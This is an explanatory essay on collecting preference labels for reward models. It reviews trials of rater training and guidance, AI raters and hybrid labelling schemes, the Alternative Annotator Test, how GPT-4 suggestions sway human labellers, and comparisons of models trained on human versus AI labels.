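High agreement among selected scores doesn't guarantee a better model. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary DPO on HelpSteer2 slightly lowered a Llama model's Arena-Hard score, while the same method on MultiPref raised it. The two datasets differ in too many ways to attribute the drop to how HelpSteer2's scores were selected.

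### Trials that varied the controls

Three published trials come close to a direct test of the controls, but none of them compares finished language models.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests rater training against a control group. Participants compared short stretches of play in a grid-world, a simple game in which a piece moves between squares. The researchers taught one group to judge each stretch by the points it earned and another to judge it by how far it fell short of the best possible play. The control group learned about the game but not how to judge it. Trained participants followed their rule more closely, and their choices produced reward functions better aligned with it. This is good evidence that training can improve what a reward model learns when there is an exact rule to teach. No exact rule defines "helpful" or "polite", so the benefit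 may be smaller for chatbot answers.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on making chatbots more engaging, tests a quality check based on agreement between raters. Three people labelled each pair of answers, and the researchers trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the pairs on which all three agreed, every label including contradictory ones, and one randomly chosen label per pair. They found that the less consistent data could also guide training effectively, but warned that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter standards.

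Agreement between raters mattered much more for the test data than for the training data. When the researchers tested the models against one random label per pair, the trained models looked hardly better than untrained ones. If individual labels are wrong 35% of the time and training raises a reward model's real accuracy from 60% to 70%, its accuracy measured against single labels would rise only from 53% to 56%. If raters' mistakes are independent, about 14% of unanimous labels would be wrong, and accuracy measured against those labels would rise from 57% to 65%. A team that tests against single labels could therefore wrongly conclude that its feedback had achieved nothing.

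*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports the trial closest to Human Science's claim about criteria. The same raters labelled three similar sets of answer pairs with different amounts of help. For one, they saw only the conversation and the two answers. For another, they also saw guidance written by a language model on the type of task, how objective it was, the qualities to look for and how to judge the pair. For the third, they could also use search engines and leading AI models.

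The researchers added each set of labels to the training data for the same initial reward model. Labels made without help raised its average score by 0.4 points, and labels made with guidance raised it by 1.1 points. The full set of tools gave the best result.

This order supports the case for clear criteria, but the differences are small. Before the trial, reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points, nearly as much as the 0.7 points that guidance seemed to add. The 0.4-point gain without help is smaller than that initial difference, so the trial doesn't show whether those labels improved the reward model. Raters with search engines may also have spent longer on each pair. A developer with a fixed budget would need to know whether spending the same money on more labels without the tools would have achieved more.

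## Using AI systems as raters

In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* trial, a language model wrote guidance and people chose between the answers. In many projects, a model now also makes the choice. The shop could give a model its rule on courtesy and directness, a customer's email and two replies, and record which reply the model picks. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that such a comparison costs one to two cents, including generating the text, while a human one costs about $1.30. An AI rater also doesn't get tired or lose pay for working slowly, but it still needs criteria and can be wrong.

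### Who labels what

In the simplest arrangement, a model labels every pair of responses. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model follows a list of written principles. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives "Choose the response that is less harmful" as an example of the instruction. Some projects write separate criteria for each request, as in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026).

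Other projects have people label only the hard cases. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) has a general-purpose model label every pair, then trains a reward model on those labels. It keeps the labels that the reward model's scores strongly support and reverses those that the scores contradict most strongly. People label some of the doubtful pairs in between, and the process repeats with a new reward model. On HH-RLHF and a dataset of Reddit summaries, the paper reports results as good as full human labelling with 6 to 7% of the human work.

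This method looks for labels that don't fit the general pattern. If the AI rater consistently favours long answers, its biased labels will fit the pattern, so people may never see them. As a safeguard, people check a sample of the well-supported labels, but that sample is less than 0.1% of the data, which would be fewer than 40 of the shop's 40,000 weekly pairs.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* uses human-verified labels to find where the reward model makes mistakes, then has AI raters label many similar pairs. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, send doubtful cases to a stronger AI judge instead of a person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, reports that many systems still keep some human supervision to maintain quality.

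### When the criteria become a prompt

For an AI rater, the prompt replaces the written guidelines. The prompt in *RLTHF* contains a task description, the customer's principles and some worked examples, which is similar to what a human rater would get.

But a gap in the criteria is harder to notice with an AI rater. In the shop's pilot, half the raters found the direct reply cold when a customer mentioned a death, and the shop learned from their disagreement that the rule needed an exception. An AI rater that applies the rule literally would pick the direct reply every time, and the shop would see no sign of a problem in its labels.

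The shop could recover some of this warning by giving the same prompt to models from different companies. Disagreements among the three AI graders that read OpenAI's model specification exposed several unclear rules in it. But models can agree on a reading that people would reject, so the shop still needs people to read some of the pairs that all the models agree on.

### Asking the same model again

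An AI rater's verdicts can vary when it judges the same pair more than once. Banerjee and colleagues had Qwen-3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, judge each pair 32 times and used the majority choice as the label. On average, 91.9% of its votes on helpfulness and 88.1% of its votes on summaries matched the majority. These figures imply that any two votes on the same pair would agree at least about 85% of the time for helpfulness and 79% for summaries. The ten people who judged pairs twice for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices, though their pairs may have been harder.

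Banerjee and colleagues also randomised the order of the answers, so that a habit of picking the first one wouldn't look like consistency. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) instead scores each pair in both orders and averages the scores.

Repeated votes don't remove a stable bias. Suppose ten of the shop's forty raters always choose the longer reply and the other thirty are always right. On pairs where the shorter reply is better, 25% of labels are wrong, but the better reply still has a lead of 1.10 in log-odds. If the shop replaces all forty with one AI rater that always chooses the longer reply, every label on those pairs is wrong, however many times the AI rater votes.

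An AI rater may also pick a winner when people would call a tie. In a small blind comparison for *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, the majority of AI judges called 23.3% of pairs ties, while the majority of human raters called about 41% ties. Both groups favoured the trained model. But if an AI rater picks winners in near-equal training pairs, the reward model will learn preferences that people may not have.

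### The Alternative Annotator Test

Hidden repeats and reading times can't show whether an AI rater's choices are right, and neither can a good benchmark score. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), an open project on preference data, tried labelling with a reward model that had scored higher on RewardBench 2 than its AI judge, and the models trained on those labels got much worse.

The shop therefore needs human labels to compare with, but the match rate is hard to interpret because some human labels may be wrong. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), an AI judge matched 68% of the human labels in a set of about 155,000 comparisons. The judge's real accuracy would be about 76% if 16% of the human labels were wrong at random, and about 86% if 25% were.

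Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead ask whether the model does about as well as another human rater would. Their test works as follows:

1. At least three people and the model label the same items. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough.
2. The developer leaves out one person, say Ana. For each item, it calculates what share of the remaining people agree with Ana and what share agree with the model.
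3. It counts how often the model's share is at least as high as Ana's, and how often Ana's is at least as high as the model's. A tie counts for both.
4. It subtracts an allowance from Ana's figure, because the model is cheaper. If a statistical test shows that the model's figure is reliably higher than what remains, the model wins against Ana.
5. It repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

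The suggested allowance is 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for skilled raters and 10 for crowd workers. Suppose that on 100 items the model is closer than Ana to the other raters on 15, Ana is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the model scores 80% and Ana scores 85%. With an allowance of 10 points, the model has to beat 75%, and its 5-point lead could easily be chance. With 20 points, it has to beat 65%, and its 15-point lead is enough to pass. The same labels can therefore lead to different decisions, depending on how much accuracy the developer will give up for a cheaper rater.

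Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets. These are the results for models that received instructions without worked examples:

| Task | Human raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship between two words | 8 crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| Comparing two chatbot conversations (MT-Bench) | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | 4 skilled raters | 5 of 6 |
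| Sentiment of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled raters | 2 of 6 |
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | 6 skilled raters | 2 of 4 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 1 of 4 |

With other prompts, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets. The exception was MT-Bench, the dataset closest to preference labelling, where passing was harder because each expert had labelled only about 82 items. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are also old.

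Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, tested newer models with a version of the test for projects in which different people label different items. For each item, the test draws three human labels, swaps one for the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if the swap reliably keeps any rise in disagreement below 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations when prompted to reason step by step. They passed in 95 when the researchers chose the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, so the choice of prompt can determine whether an AI rater passes.

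One of the datasets consisted of labelled photographs with known correct answers. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people on it, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test can identify an accurate rater when there is a right answer.

Testing a model against human raters is less reliable when people rarely agree. In Calderon and colleagues' test with three people and two possible answers, the model and one person are compared on how often they match the other two. Whenever those two disagree, the model and the person tie, because each matches one of them. A model that flips a coin therefore trails the person by only about half of kappa. If kappa is 0.25, the gap is 12.5 points, so a coin flip would pass a test that lets the model trail by 20 points, given enough items. Calderon and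 colleagues recommend a smaller allowance when agreement is low, and Omar and colleagues recommend their own test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell below that.

### Why a model can pass by sharing people's mistakes

Both tests use other people's labels as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the task is to choose between labels, the ideal model under their test always gives the majority's answer, even when the majority is wrong.

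The effect appears with the shop's hurried raters, who favour longer replies. If three of them take the test with an AI rater that never makes a mistake, the AI scores about one point lower than the person left out. An AI rater that always picks the longer reply scores nine points higher than that person.

Similarly, on SummEval, Mistral's small open model had the best average result under Calderon and colleagues' measure, although its scores barely correlated with people's. When judging whether summaries were consistent with the source, people gave the top score 89% of the time, and Mistral's model did much the same.

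A model can also pass the test overall but disagree with a smaller group of raters. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, Omar and colleagues found four models that passed when compared with the whole pool of raters. When they repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed among Latinx raters.

The human sample should therefore come from people who have the time and knowledge to judge well. If the shop has only one such expert, Calderon and colleagues suggest testing whether the AI rater or the ordinary raters come closer to her judgement.

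### Showing people the AI's choice first

A developer might combine human and AI raters by having people review the AI's labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, five people read each of 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid vaccines in New York and marked which of 20 themes it contained. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions, either as text or already highlighted on the form.

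| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| Share of GPT-4's labels that most people also chose | 40% | 81 to 87% |
| GPT-4's score against people's majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The suggestions didn't save time, although some of the extra seconds may have gone to answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw them felt more confident and mostly accepted them. The last row uses F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed labels and wrongly added ones. GPT-4 gave the same labels in both cases, so its apparent improvement came entirely from the change in the human labels. The count for one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 excerpts to 19.

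Ordinary checks would have missed this. People failed about 12% of the comprehension questions, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't. Raters also tend to agree more when they all see the same suggestion or secretly copy the same chatbot.

The experiment doesn't prove that the suggestions made the labels worse, because the themes were open to interpretation and people working alone often disagreed with each other. It also used older models and did not involve preference labels. Still, an example shows the risk for preference work. Suppose the shop's AI rater is right on 75% of pairs and its human raters, working alone, are right on 85%, with independent mistakes. They would agree on 67.5% of pairs. If the human raters accept the AI's choice without thinking half the time, only 80% of their labels are right, but agreement rises to about 84%.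 The shop would overestimate its AI rater, partly because people had copied it. To prevent this, raters should choose before they see the suggestion, and the labels used for testing should come from people who never see one.

### Models trained on human, AI and mixed labels

In earlier experiments, AI preferences worked about as well as human ones for summaries and helpful dialogue. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* adds that people rated the model trained on AI preferences as more harmless.

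Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI labels at equal cost. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first on the preferred answers and then on the preference pairs with DPO. A budget of $1,000 buys 769 human-labelled examples of helpful dialogue or about 98,000 AI-labelled ones. At every budget they tried for both sources, from $100 to $1,000, the AI data did at least as well as the human data. When they spent $13,000 on 10,000 human-labelled examples, two of the three models beat the best result with AI data on helpfulness, but none did on summaries.

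Training on a small amount of human data made one model worse. Summaries from Qwen-2.5-7B won 41% of comparisons with reference summaries before training and 20% after training on 230 human-labelled examples. The model needed about 6,000 examples to recover. When 95 to 99% of a $13,000 budget went to human data and the rest to AI data, the mixed runs almost always did worse than the better of the two sources alone. For Llama summaries, the win rate was 52 to 56% with mixed data, 59% with the best human data and 72% with the best AI data.

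These results count against the claim that feedback achieves nothing without calibrated raters, since the AI data improved the models without any human raters in the project. However, the AI data may have done better than the human data because its answers were better, rather than because an AI rated them. A recent model wrote the AI-labelled conversations and answers, while much of the human data contains older text. Another AI model, gpt-oss-20b, judged the results. It agreed with two of the researchers on 66 to 78% of comparisons, but they checked only 50 for each task. It may also share preferences with the AI rater that labelled the training data.

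*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, because it changed the labels on existing HH-RLHF pairs instead of using new text. A small classifier chose the winner of each pair based on a language model's internal activations, and people judged the trained models. With IPO, the DPO variant that limits how far the preferred response's lead can grow, the model trained on the classifier's labels won 76.2% of comparisons with one trained on 50,000 original labels. With ordinary DPO, the classifier's labels produced a worse model than the original labels did, but a clearly better one than random labels. The human evaluation was small, but the reversal suggests that the better source of labels can depend on the training method.
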